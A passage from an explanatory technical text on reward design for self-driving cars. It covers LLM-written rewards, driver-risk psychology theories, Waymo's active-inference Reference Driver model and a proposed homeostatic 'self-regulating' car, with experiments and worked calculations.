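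A new group of judges compared the best cars with several alternatives. Eureka, an earlier method, keeps only the best reward in each round. The "automatic" versions replace the human judges with a hand-written score. The expert reward is a weighted sum whose weights came from an exhaustive search.

| Driver | Elo score |
|---|---|
| Human | 1586 |
| REvolve | 1575 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1529 |
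| Eureka with human judges | 1499 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1411 |
| Expert-designed reward | 1397 |

Under the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer the human driver over REvolve in about 52% of pairs and over the expert-designed reward in about 75%.

That near-tie does not mean the car drove as well as a person. When Hazra and colleagues used the winning reward to train a car in a busier setting, it lasted 135 steps on average, while the human completed all 1,000. They suspect the car fell short because its vision system sometimes missed oncoming vehicles, so the reward may not be the cause. The winning reward still did better than Eureka's (99 steps) and the expert's (71).

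The method takes a lot of computation, about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors per generation, but engineers can read the resulting reward, which is harder with a neural network trained on preferences. The reward is still a sum, because GPT-4's instructions were to add up the terms it chose.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) reduced the human work to comments from one person. Their system had to turn a single sentence about winning races, obeying the rules and being a good sport into a reward for a racing game. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards, the system trained cars on five of them, and a vision-language model picked the best car. The person then commented on that car.

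In all ten runs, the cars stayed within set limits on contact with other cars and time off the track. Cars from three of the runs beat GT Sophy, a champion-level program with a reward that experts had refined over a long period. When a language model supplied the comments instead, only three of ten runs stayed within the limits. The models used are now old, so current ones may need less help.

The automated judge agreed with people 74% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (79%). The system also used the trajectory alignment coefficient from the audit section to screen rewards before training, but the screening probably helped little, because it needed around 100 comparisons to be clearly better than guessing and each run collected at most 40. After Ma and colleagues retuned the weights, the generated rewards correlated almost perfectly with the best one, so the model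 was mostly proposing the same terms with different weights.

Success is easier to check in racing than on a road because a race has a finishing order. For road driving, Peng and colleagues have vision-language models write the reward along with a series of increasingly hard training tasks, and they judge the result by how often the car succeeds. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that REvolve and Eureka produce complicated rewards because they treat a complex task as a single whole, and it proposes a simpler reward for each stage.

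Rewards revised by newer language models still involve the old trade-offs. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), GPT-5.2 revised a reward for steering through bends. Its first revision improved some measures of steering but reduced the car's overall progress, so the reward needed further adjustment, much as it would with manual trial and error.

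### Whose judgement counts

REvolve's judges were spectators, and people who have to share the road with the car may look for other things. An experiment at the University of Warwick, published in 2024, had 124 students control a pedestrian crossing the road in a simple computer game. After each encounter, they rated the safety of the car's speed, position and steering from −3 to +3. Their ratings determined which car they met next, out of 125 that had been trained in advance with slightly different rewards.

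The median rating for position and steering rose from −1.33 to −0.66 over the first ten encounters and improved little after that. Cars driven by a person had a median of 1.67, but this comparison is harsh on the learned cars, which the researchers had deliberately left only partly trained.

The same person can also give different answers as a citizen and as a customer. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents about cars that must choose who dies. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

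In the third survey, however, participants said they were less likely to buy a car that would minimise deaths than one that would protect its passengers. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median ratings for likelihood of buying were 19 and 50 out of 100, respectively. In the fourth survey, participants rated the self-sacrificing car as highly moral and were happy for others to have it, but gave it fewer points as a car for themselves.

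These answers don't violate the utility axioms, because someone can consistently want every other car to minimise deaths and their own car to protect them. But a reward learned from moral judgements would then differ from one learned from the same people's purchases, and improving the learning algorithm would not settle which to use.

Participants also disliked the obvious solution, regulation that would bind everyone equally. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the law required to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented by delaying the adoption of cars that crash less often.

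The warning rests on what people said they would buy in 2015, when hardly any of them could have ridden in a self-driving car. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that these attitudes may not last. They recruited participants from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers don't necessarily represent the country, and their scenarios left no doubt about who would die.

Ordinary driving mostly involves small risks. A car that gives a cyclist an extra half-metre may have to move closer to an oncoming lorry, which shifts a little of the danger from the cyclist to the passenger. A company that learned the reward only from passengers' ratings would have no ratings from the cyclist.

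## How people regulate risk: driver psychology and Waymo's reference driver

Engineers who infer a reward from recorded driving assume that drivers roughly maximise some score. Psychologists who study driving have mostly assumed instead that a driver monitors one quantity, such as risk or difficulty, and acts to keep it at a certain level or below a limit.

The idea goes back to 1938, when J. J. Gibson and L. E. Crooks proposed that drivers see a "field of safe travel", made up of the paths the car can take unimpeded. *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020) describes their work as the first attempt at a unified theory of driving. Three later theories differ over what drivers regulate and how.

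Gerald Wilde's 1982 theory of *risk homeostasis* is named after the body's ability to hold its temperature steady. According to Haga (2018), in *リスクホメオスタシス説* ("Risk Homeostasis Theory"), drivers compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept, and act to close the gap. They slow down if the road seems dangerous and overtake if it seems safe. Wilde applied the same process to slower decisions, such as whether to service the car, and then to all the road users of a country together. The theory's contentious claim is that drivers who perceive less risk than they are willing to accept will take more.

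Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed in 1976 that drivers correct their driving only when perceived risk rises above a threshold. In Summala's later work, drivers keep safety margins and normally feel no risk while they stay within them. Ray Fuller's 2005 theory replaces risk with difficulty, which depends on how the demands of the road compare with the driver's capability. Rain raises the demands and tiredness lowers the capability, and drivers can compensate for either by slowing down.

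| Theory | What the driver monitors | Response to an unusually easy road |
|---|---|---|
| Wilde | perceived risk, against a target | takes more risk until it is back at the target |
| Näätänen and Summala | perceived risk, against a limit | carries on at the speed they wanted anyway |
| Fuller | task difficulty, against a preferred level | speeds up until driving is as hard as usual |

Kolekar and colleagues object that a driver aiming for a target level of risk would correct constantly, for example to stay in the centre of the lane, whereas real drivers drift within the lane. This objection applies to an exact target, but a driver who tolerated some deviation from the target would behave much like one with a risk threshold.

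Experiments in which drivers could not always see the road support the general idea that people regulate risk. In the 1960s, John Senders and colleagues had people drive in a helmet with a visor that repeatedly blocked their view. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, recount that drivers slowed down when the experimenters lengthened the blind intervals. When the experimenters set the speed and let drivers work the visor, people chose shorter blind intervals at higher speeds. They were evidently managing their uncertainty, but they could have been either aiming for a certain level of it or keeping it below a limit.

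### The dispute over risk homeostasis

People do adapt to some safety measures. Wilde's critics deny that they adapt enough to cancel the benefit.

In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, Wilde, Robertson and Pless (2002) argued for and against the theory. Wilde pointed to countries that switched from driving on the left to the right, where accidents fell for a while and then returned to their old level. He explained that drivers overestimated the danger at first and took extra care. This is decent evidence that perceived risk affects driving, but drivers with a risk threshold would also take extra care if the roads suddenly seemed more dangerous.

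The critics have more direct evidence on full compensation. Drivers in Newfoundland did not drive more riskily after a seat-belt law, and people with airbags still fasten their belts. In the United States, car-occupant deaths per mile fell by nearly two-thirds between 1964 and 1990, and changes to vehicles account for 90% of the fall. US road deaths per person also fell, by 26% between 1966 and 1987. This matters because Wilde's theory concerns accidents per person, and people could have cancelled the per-mile gain by driving more.

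Wilde had faced similar objections before. In *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data* (Wilde, 1986), he argued that seven cases against the theory, from a paper by Leonard Evans, did not justify rejecting it. Part of the trouble is that nobody observes the target level of risk directly, so a supporter can always explain a lasting fall in deaths as a fall in the risk people want. This makes the theory hard to refute and not very informative.

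Adaptation also seems to depend on whether drivers notice a change and can do something about it. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which encourage people to drive faster, with shatterproof windscreens, which do not. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes et al. ran a simulation where participants could offset a change in risk through their own driving, and found that participants overcompensated on specific behaviours. The researchers count this as support for Wilde, but it is better evidence that people adapt than that they hold risk constant.

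Psychologists still use the theory. *Behind the Wheel of a Truck Simulator* describes a computerised test based on it. People are shown 24 traffic situations and press a key when a manoeuvre becomes too dangerous to attempt. The test measures a limit on the danger people will accept, so it would suit Summala's theory at least as well.

### A field of risk ahead of the car

Kolekar and colleagues turned the threshold theory into a working model. They divide the scene into a grid and calculate

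perceived risk = sum over all squares of (belief that the car will be there × cost of being there)

The cost is 0 for the driver's own lane, 500 for the area beyond the road edge and 2,500 for another car. The belief forms a field that stretches as far as the car will travel in 3.5 seconds. It is strongest near the car and widens as the driver turns the wheel, because steering is less precise in a sharp turn. On the line straight ahead, its strength is

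0.0064 × (distance covered in 3.5 seconds − distance ahead)²

For a point 20 m ahead, that is 1.44 at 10 m/s and 16 at 20 m/s, so doubling the speed makes an obstacle there count about 11 times as much.

The simulated driver tries to keep this risk below the threshold rather than minimise it. While the risk is below the threshold, the driver follows the road and moves towards a desired speed. When the risk exceeds the threshold, the driver looks for a steering angle that would bring it back down. If there is one, they steer just enough to do that and can go on accelerating. If there isn't, they choose the least risky angle and brake.

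The team fitted the model to one 25-year-old man, who drove a simulated track ten times normally and ten times after being told to go faster. For the faster style, the team kept the shape of the field and the costs the same and changed only the control settings, raising the threshold from 3,000 to 5,200 and the desired speed from 78 to 94 km/h.

The researchers then compared the model with published studies of seven driving tasks. Like people, the simulated driver cut corners more on tighter bends, slowed down on narrow lanes, and moved away from parked cars and oncoming traffic. When cars were parked along both sides, steering away from one row meant approaching the other, so the driver slowed down instead. The model also reproduced trends in following distance, braking and overtaking. The comparisons cover only the direction of each effect and sometimes its rough size, so they don't show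 that the model predicts any particular person's path.

The simulated driver also makes mistakes. After overtaking, it stays partly in the other lane because the risk there remains below the threshold. At a junction, it would speed up because there is more open road. Kolekar and colleagues suggest adding "tactical" costs for junctions, traffic lights and crossings, but designers would then again have to anticipate every situation and assign it a number.

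Perceived risk is a sum of costs weighted by belief, which is close to an average cost, but the model uses it as a limit, as Mobileye does with its safe distances. A limit on an average conflicts with the independence axiom, as it did at the left turn. If people drive like this, no utility function over drives fully describes their preferences. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* extends the threshold idea to two merging drivers, who become more aggressive or more cautious when the researchers change the drivers' thresholds.

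### Preferences written as expectations

*Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience, created by Karl Friston, in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. In 2023, Engström and colleagues, from Waymo and two US universities, used it to model everyday driving. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), a study by Waymo and Delft University of Technology, extended that model to emergencies.

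The simulated driver chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*:

expected free energy = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

*Pragmatic value* measures how well a plan's expected observations match the driver's preferences. The theory represents preferences as probabilities, with preferred observations treated as more probable. A driver therefore expects to travel at a chosen speed and not to crash, and a crash is extremely surprising. A plan's pragmatic value is the average logarithm of these probabilities, summed over its steps.

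The logarithm turns this unusual description into something familiar. The preference for speed is a bell curve around the desired speed, and the logarithm of a bell curve is a squared penalty. A narrower curve means a heavier penalty. The model multiplies the probabilities for speed, acceleration, lane position and so on, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. With the values that Schumann and colleagues chose, and leaving out constants, the main penalties for each 0.2-second step are:

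| Preference | Penalty per step |
|---|---|
| Keep the desired speed | 2 × (difference in m/s)² |
| Accelerate and brake gently | 50 × (acceleration in m/s²)² |
| Stay in the lane | 1,000 on a lane line or in an opposing lane |
| Stay on the road | 15,000 off the road |
| Avoid collisions | 10,000 after a collision at a relative speed of 10 m/s |

The pragmatic part also includes preferences for steering smoothly and leaving room to stop. It is therefore a weighted sum, and the researchers mostly tuned the weights by hand to match human behaviour.

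*Epistemic value* is how much the driver expects to learn. It is high when a plan could lead to many different observations and each would be a reliable sign of what is there. A glance in the mirror before changing lanes has epistemic value only if the driver doesn't already know whether the next lane is clear. Because the formula adds the two values, the driver can give up some speed or lane position in return for information.

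### Looking past a parked bus

Engström and colleagues' main example is a simulated driver approaching a parked bus at 10 m/s. The driver believes there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian is behind the bus and about to step out. In a narrow lane, where the car can only go straight, the driver slows down, sees that nobody is there, and speeds up again.

This slowing comes entirely from pragmatic value. The driver prefers not to hit anyone and not to brake hard, and at a lower speed it can avoid both if a pedestrian appears. An ordinary planner with a collision penalty and the same 20% belief would also slow down. Epistemic value matters when the lane is wide enough to move sideways. The driver then moves left, sees behind the bus after about two seconds instead of three, and speeds up sooner. When the researchers set the belief to 0%, the driver neither slowed down nor moved over, as a falsely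 confident driver would.

The model has no term for buses or for looking around them. The same formula also makes a simulated driver who is using a phone look up at the road, although the researchers had to add a preference for looking at the phone. The driver becomes less certain of the car's position in the lane with each second of looking away, until a glance at the road is worth more than looking at the phone. The driver slows down and looks up more often in a narrower lane, as people do.

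Deciding how much a piece of information should be worth is harder. By the formula, finding out whether the pedestrian is there resolves a 20% uncertainty and is worth 0.5 units, the same as the penalty for driving 1 m/s too slowly for one step of the 2023 model. But when Engström and colleagues estimated the value from samples of possible situations, positions with a view behind the bus scored about 75 units more than positions without one. The trade-off between information and speed seems to depend a good deal on how the modeller represents uncertainty.

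The information bonus also makes up for a simplification in the planning. The model scores each plan as a fixed sequence of actions, without accounting for how the driver would adjust the plan after seeing behind the bus. A planner that accounted for this could move left without any bonus, because seeing behind the bus sooner would let it speed up sooner.

### Braking or steering

In an emergency, the simulated driver of Schumann and colleagues goes through these steps:

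1. Judge the other vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast it grows. Very slow growth goes unnoticed.
2. Imagine 75 ways the situation could develop, mostly ones in which the other driver obeys the rules. Once that driver breaks a rule, the imagined paths include more violations.
3. Keep to the current plan, but add up how badly it is expected to turn out. The researchers call this accumulated surprise.
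4. When the total reaches a threshold, make a new plan. Start with 100 candidates covering the next six seconds, and refine the best ones over ten rounds.
5. Begin the best plan found, allowing 0.2 seconds to move a foot between pedals.

In one simulation, the simulated driver was travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds behind another car, when that car suddenly braked. The driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to react and 0.2 to change pedals, so its own car began to slow after 1.4 seconds.

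The penalties explain why the driver tends to brake at low speeds and swerve at high ones. A driver who has had to stop loses 2 × 10² = 200 per step if they wanted to travel at 10 m/s, and 2 × 25² = 1,250 if they wanted to travel at 25 m/s. The penalty for driving in the opposing lane is 1,000. If we ignore the penalties for braking and steering, stopping is therefore better below about 22 m/s and changing lanes is better above it. But a short gap requires hard braking, which has a large penalty of its own, so swerving can become more attractive at lower speeds, as it did in the simulations at 15 m/s.

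### Tests against human drivers

The team tuned the model on two kinds of emergency and then tested it on a third without changing any settings.

The researchers ran 896 simulations of a car braking ahead, with different speeds and gaps. The simulated driver's response times closely followed the trend in a meta-analysis of human studies, and it braked harder in more urgent situations, as people do. The only collisions came at the shortest gap, half a second. Data on when people swerve instead of braking were too sparse for a proper comparison.

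The comparison for an oncoming car that drifts across the road used 21 or 22 people per condition in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Most people escaped towards the opposite lane when the other car cut across steeply, and steered towards the shoulder when it came only partly into their lane. At the angle in between, most crashed. The model showed the same pattern and crashed in 82% of the in-between cases. Its median response times were also close to people's, but it did not reproduce how their steering times varied with the angle.

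The unseen test used a Canadian simulator study in which a car turned right into the participant's path without giving way. The study provided 26 first responses for each of two versions, one in which the other car had been waiting and one in which it never stopped. Both the participants and the simulated driver avoided most collisions in the first version and often crashed in the second. Their median response times generally differed by no more than 0.2 seconds. This is the strongest result because the researchers had not fitted the model to these data, but the test involves only one other vehicle, which never reacts to the driver.

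Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the build-up of surprise, the driver reacted much too fast and avoided every crash with the car that never stopped. When the driver was made certain of what the other vehicle would do next, there were no crashes with the oncoming car or the turning car. With ten times as many candidate plans, the crash rate in the in-between case of the oncoming car fell from 82% to 52%. A driver in these emergencies can do little to learn more, so removing epistemic value made no significant difference except to response times behind a braking car. The researchers acknowledge that the rest of the model resembles an established engineering method for planning under uncertainty.

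The model's objective is ordinary, and its human-like crashes come largely from uncertainty about what the other driver will do, limited planning, and a delay before changing plans. The steady build-up of surprise also fits the merging experiments, where people held the pedal still and then changed it abruptly. But the model has 13 hand-tuned settings, and small changes to the collision penalty made the fit much worse. A different combination of penalties and mental limits could probably fit these few situations equally well.

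### Waymo's Reference Driver

Waymo calls the model ReD, for Reference Driver, and uses it to assess how well its self-driving system avoids crashes, not to drive its cars. ReD estimates how a careful and competent person would have handled a conflict, and Waymo's engineers can compare their software's behavior with that estimate. An earlier Waymo benchmark, NIEON, focuses on when an attentive driver would respond. ReD also covers whether the driver brakes or swerves, and how they adjust as the situation develops.

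For a benchmark, human limits are useful. A reference driver that reacted instantly would show what is physically possible, which is a different standard from what one can expect of a person. But Schumann and colleagues fitted the model to what participants typically did, and typical behaviour need not be careful or competent. A self-driving car that crashed in half of the in-between cases with the oncoming car would beat the simulated driver comfortably. (Waymo's record on real roads comes in a later section.)

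Waymo also has an interest in how strict the standard is. Four of the seven researchers worked for Waymo, which also partly funded the work at Delft. Outsiders can check the model because its code is public under a non-commercial licence that allows benchmarking in academic publications. Waymo says it is working with regulators and standards organisations on how to use such models.

In *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues extend the model to simulate two road users who respond to each other. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) adds the driver's emotions.

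### Still one number

Expected free energy ranks every plan on a single scale, so active inference does not escape the single objective. Its pragmatic part is even a weighted sum with fixed weights, though many of its terms are squared distances from a target, which lets it choose middle options that a plain sum would exclude. (The next section takes up the proposal to build a car around such targets.)

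The information term is more unusual because it depends on what the driver believes. Two drivers in the same position on the same road can get different scores for the same glance if only one of them already knows what is behind the bus. A reward that depends only on the physical situation and the action cannot express this difference. Adding the driver's beliefs as an input makes it possible, just as adding a clock allowed a step-by-step reward to express squared delay at the left turn. A utility function over whole drives can also include the information term, as long as the record of a drive includes what the driver believed at the start and what they saw.

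A general reward for learning saves the designer from writing separate rewards for mirrors, parked buses and blind corners, but it can also reward useless knowledge. Suppose there is an even chance that a dog is behind a garden fence it cannot get past. Under the formula, finding out is worth 0.69 units, more than the penalty for driving 1 m/s too slowly for one step of the 2023 model. A driver who only wanted to arrive safely and on time would not slow down to look.

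These models also leave out most of a trip's purpose. In their tests, Schumann and colleagues set the desired speed to the car's speed at the start of the simulation, and the model planned no more than six seconds ahead. A good match to human braking is therefore little evidence of how much risk people accept to get home ten minutes earlier.

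## A car that regulates itself: the homeostatic proposal

Waymo's reference driver aims for a desired speed. In *The need of a "self" for self-driving cars*, Schmalzried (2024) proposes building a whole car around targets, most of them for the car's own condition. Sensors would monitor its wheels, bodywork, engine and battery, and the car would drive so as to keep them near their best state. Like Wilde's theory of risk, the proposal is modeled on the homeostasis of a living body. The paper includes no experiment, so the evidence has to come from its reasoning and from tests on much simpler simulated creatures.

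### Scoring objects by the damage they threaten

Schmalzried proposes a car that does without most object recognition. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) feed a neural network, which predicts how contact with whatever lies in each direction would affect the car's condition. Each prediction is a score, where 1 means safe and 0.01 means extremely dangerous. Another vehicle might score 0.3.

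The scores form a map of 90 to 120 rings around the car, half a metre apart, at three heights: on the road, level with the car and above it. The network updates the map every 50 milliseconds from the last second of sensor data. An object approaching quickly gets a worse score in advance. Scores recover gradually after a danger has passed, in case a pedestrian who has walked away turns round.

The car learns these scores by crashing into walls, balls and plastic bags as often as possible in a simulator. Training compares the damage the car predicted with the damage the simulated physics produces. A plastic bag does no damage, so the car learns to drive through it instead of swerving. This is the most attractive part of the proposal, because a car trained this way might cope with debris that no engineer had labelled.

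But a harmless object can be a sign of danger. In Schmalzried's own example, a football bounces off the bodywork and the car learns to ignore footballs. A child may be running after the ball, though. The network could learn that connection too, but only if the simulator includes children who chase balls.

The map's range is also short, since it treats everything ten metres away or farther the same. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers ten metres in half a second and needs about 33 m to stop, even if it brakes at 6 m/s².

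The car also can't choose what to do from a damage score alone. A stopped car and a fallen tree may look equally dangerous, but it makes sense to wait behind the car and turn round at the tree. Schmalzried therefore adds a simple language of driving commands, which the car attaches to the map, and a program to resolve conflicts between the commands and the damage scores.

### People as a hand-set number

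Hitting a pedestrian usually damages a car less than hitting a wall. To stop the car from hitting the pedestrian instead, Schmalzried would program the simulator to treat hitting a person as near-total damage. The car then has to recognise people, so the approach still needs some of the object recognition it was meant to avoid.

It also gives the car a reason to stay as far from people as possible, which is a problem for a taxi. Schmalzried acknowledges this and suggests two fixes. People would stop counting as a special danger below a certain speed, and the car would earn credits for carrying them safely. He doesn't specify the speed, but it would have to be very low, because a car moving at walking pace can still run over a small child.

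When the car has passengers, a separate indicator, based on crash-test dummy data, would represent their health. If a rock is about to break the windscreen, for example, the car should slow down gradually and let the glass break, because a violent swerve could hurt the people inside. Schmalzried concedes that conflicts between protecting passengers and protecting pedestrians could make the car's decisions unpredictable. He wants people to examine such cases in simulation and correct the car's scores by hand.

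Human safety therefore enters as a number that the designer chooses, just like the collision penalty in an ordinary reward. The bounded scale makes this number worse because it leaves little room to penalize further harm. If hitting one pedestrian lowers the car's condition from 1 to 0.02, hitting five more might lower it by only another 0.01. Wrecking the car against a wall also scores about the same as killing someone. The rulebook avoids both problems by measuring the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies.

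### Giving a parked car a reason to leave

Schmalzried recognises that a car whose main goal is to preserve itself might never move. An animal that sits still gets hungry, but a parked car's condition hardly changes. His solution is to make a trip work like hunger. If a destination requires 30% of the battery, the software lowers the perceived charge by 30% plus a premium.

Suppose the real charge is 80% and the premium is 5%. The perceived charge falls to 45% and stays there if the car remains parked. If the car drives, it arrives with a real charge of 50% and the artificial deduction ends. This gain of five points comes entirely from the premium. The car also earns "charging credits" on arrival to make up for the energy used. If these restore all 30 points used on the trip, the total gain is 35 points.

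Schmalzried points out, however, that a car with a very low battery might accept a collision to reach a charger sooner, so he ranks the bodywork and wheels above the battery and motor. Like any strict ranking that puts safety first, this one would keep the car parked permanently.

If the ranking is only a heavier weight, the audit's method applies. Suppose a point of bodywork counts the same as a point of charge. Arrival gains 0.35 and the worst possible crash loses 0.99, so the indifference point is

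0.99 ÷ 0.35 + 0.5 = 3.3 route lengths per crash

or 33 km on a 10 km route. To reach the 2,000 km per crash that the audit estimated for a drunk teenager, bodywork would need about 70 times the weight of the battery. Schmalzried says that the initial weights are crucial but doesn't propose any.

### Reward as movement towards a target

The mathematics for such a car already exists in neuroscience. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's condition as a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, each with a target h₁\*, h₂\* and so on. Its *drive* is the distance from those targets:

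D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where *n* and *m* are numbers that the modeller chooses. With both set to 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the reduction in drive:

reward = D before − D after

Food therefore rewards a hungry animal and punishes one that has already eaten enough.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that if the animal discounts future rewards, the behaviour with the highest return also keeps it closest to its targets over time. For time steps numbered from zero, adding up the rewards gives

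return = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting distance D₀ is fixed, so the car can raise its return only by making the later distances smaller. Without discounting, the rewards over a period add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, whatever happens in between, so a car that crashed and was then repaired would score the same as one that never crashed.

Discounting removes that tie, but the score still depends on how long the damage lasts. With a discount factor very close to one, a dent that takes ten hours to repair counts about ten times as much as one that takes an hour. That may be sensible for dents, but the designer would have to make sure that repairing the car didn't also restore the points it lost for injuring someone.

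### The left turn again

At the left turn described earlier, the targets are no delay and no risk. Dividing delay by 60 and risk by 10, as before, gives these distances from the targets:

| Option | Delay | Risk | Plain sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edge forward | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| Go at once | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Squaring makes the middle option best. It stays best if the designer multiplies the risk term by any number between about 0.53 and 1.83, so the weights don't have to be perfect.

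This choice results from the squaring, though, not from anything specific to living bodies. The soft-maximin function of Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas led to the same choice for the same reason. Summing the squares also still reduces the objectives to a single number.

Squaring a probability also breaks the independence axiom. A 50% chance of facing a risk of 6 per million, and otherwise no risk, leads to a collision exactly as often as a certain risk of 3 per million, but the gamble scores 0.18 on average and the certain risk scores 0.09. The earlier penalty, delay² + 350 × risk, avoids this problem by squaring only the delay.

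The square root in the distance formula can do more harm. Suppose a scrape would damage the bodywork by 0.3. With a full battery, the scrape raises the drive from 0 to 0.30, but with the battery 80 points below its target, it raises the drive only from 0.80 to 0.85. Keramati and Gutkin count this effect as a success of their theory, because hunger does suppress an animal's other interests. In a car, it would make scrapes matter less when the battery was nearly flat, which is the fault Schmalzried's ranking is supposed to prevent. Adding up the squares without taking the root removes the effect.

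Targets work best for driving objectives where a value can be too low or too high, such as following distance or the time a car waits before pulling out. A car can't have too few collisions, so a target of zero works like an ordinary penalty.

### Simulated animals and real robots

A homeostatic agent can act before something goes wrong. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which animals received a daily signal followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the signal came without the injection and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent with the drive-reduction reward learned to do the same. A car might similarly learn to charge before a cold night.

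In another simulation, an agent started 30 units from its target and could move one unit at a time in either direction. It had no information about which states were dangerous, yet in a million steps it never went more than 40 units from the target. Each small step away brought a small punishment, which discouraged the next one. Road accidents rarely come with such gradual warnings. A car can go from perfect condition to a fatal collision in a second or two.

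In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues made the task more lifelike. Their simulated agent uses up its resources continuously, gets tired and has to sleep. It moves around a small two-dimensional world, at first without knowing where the resources are or how its body responds to its actions. One neural network learns to predict how the agent's state will change, and another learns to predict how far the agent is likely to be from its targets in future. After training, the agent could find the resource it needed.

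The world was also easy because it had no other agents or randomness, and its resources never moved or ran out. Laurencon and colleagues warn that learning becomes difficult when the agent has many internal variables, and they leave social behaviour to later work. A car in traffic faces all of these complications at once.

*Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several definitions of the homeostatic reward and found that the reduction in drive worked best. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reports that a 2024 project by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi showed the approach working in real-world systems. It also describes a version by Zack Dulberg and colleagues in which each need has its own learner and the learners compete to choose the next action. This version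 seemed to handle complex environments better than a single learner, which gives designers a practical reason to keep objectives separate.

*A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* (2024) describes a test on a social robot called Mini, whose simulated needs include hunger, thirst, boredom and fatigue. Over 300 time steps, its well-being rose from 50 to about 90 out of 100. The score couldn't reach 100 because while Mini attended to one need, the others grew worse. None of these tests involved driving in traffic, and Mini had only its own needs to meet, not those of others such as pedestrians.

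### Credits and overeating

A reviewer for the journal eLife objected to Keramati and Gutkin's theory that people often act against homeostasis, for example by overeating or taking drugs. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus for very tasty food that doesn't depend on need:

reward = D before − D after + T

In the simulation, an agent that started out hungry ate ordinary food until it reached its target and stayed there. When given the tasty food, it settled above the target.

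Charging credits could have the same effect. If the car earns credits for every trip and can save them up, another trip brings a reward even when its battery is full and its bodywork perfect. A taxi company would probably welcome this, since it needs cars that keep working. But the credits are an ordinary reward for arrival, so the earlier questions about how much risk an arrival is worth apply to them too. Capping the credits would restore the target, but the taxi would stop accepting passengers once it had enough.

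### Would a car that looks after itself look after others?

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether homeostatic agents help each other. In the simplest version, one agent controls the food and can either eat or pass food to a partner who has no other way of getting any. The agent with the food learned by trial and error under four conditions:

- It regulated only its own energy and could not observe its partner's.
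- It could also observe its partner's energy.
- Its drive included half of its partner's drive, but it could not observe its partner's energy.
- Its drive included half of its partner's drive, and it could observe its partner's energy.

Agents learned to share reliably only when their own drive included their partner's. Observing the partner's need made no difference by itself, but when the drives were linked this way, it helped agents pass food when the partner needed it most. The results were similar when the agent had to carry the food across a grid, and when both agents could move around freely.

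The added term puts a weight on someone else's outcome, and a weight of one half corresponds to a social value orientation of about 27 degrees. The researchers added this concern for the partner themselves rather than deriving it from homeostasis, much as Schmalzried adds a penalty for hitting people.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, are more hopeful. They argue that an agent that can be damaged or destroyed has to preserve its future options, which often depend on others in a shared world. Over a long enough period, keeping others able to act therefore becomes part of how the agent looks after itself. They offer an argument and a framework for studying it, but no experiment.

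The experiment by Yoshida and Man does not refute this. In the version with free movement, either agent could have an accident and would then need its partner to bring food, so a selfish agent had some reason to keep its partner alive. But accidents happened to each agent only about once in 2,000 steps. The experiment used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an agent's next accident only about 5% of its full weight on average. The agents may have discounted the future too heavily to benefit from helping.

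Still, the argument applies poorly to strangers on a road. A robotaxi's ability to keep operating hardly depends on the particular cyclist it is overtaking. It does depend on the trust of the public and the regulator, which a sensor in the bodywork does not measure. A car can also frighten a cyclist or hold up an ambulance without being damaged itself.

The proposal also has almost no reciprocity. Schmalzried wants cars to warn one another about hazards, with rewards for useful warnings and penalties for false ones. They would also share records of unexpected damage after people had checked them, so that other cars didn't learn from one vandal attack that all humans are dangerous. None of this covers how a car should treat a human driver who has just let it in. A designer could add a balance of favours given and received, as in the merging example, with a target of zero, which would suit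 the homeostatic approach.

### Why bounded objectives appeal to safety researchers

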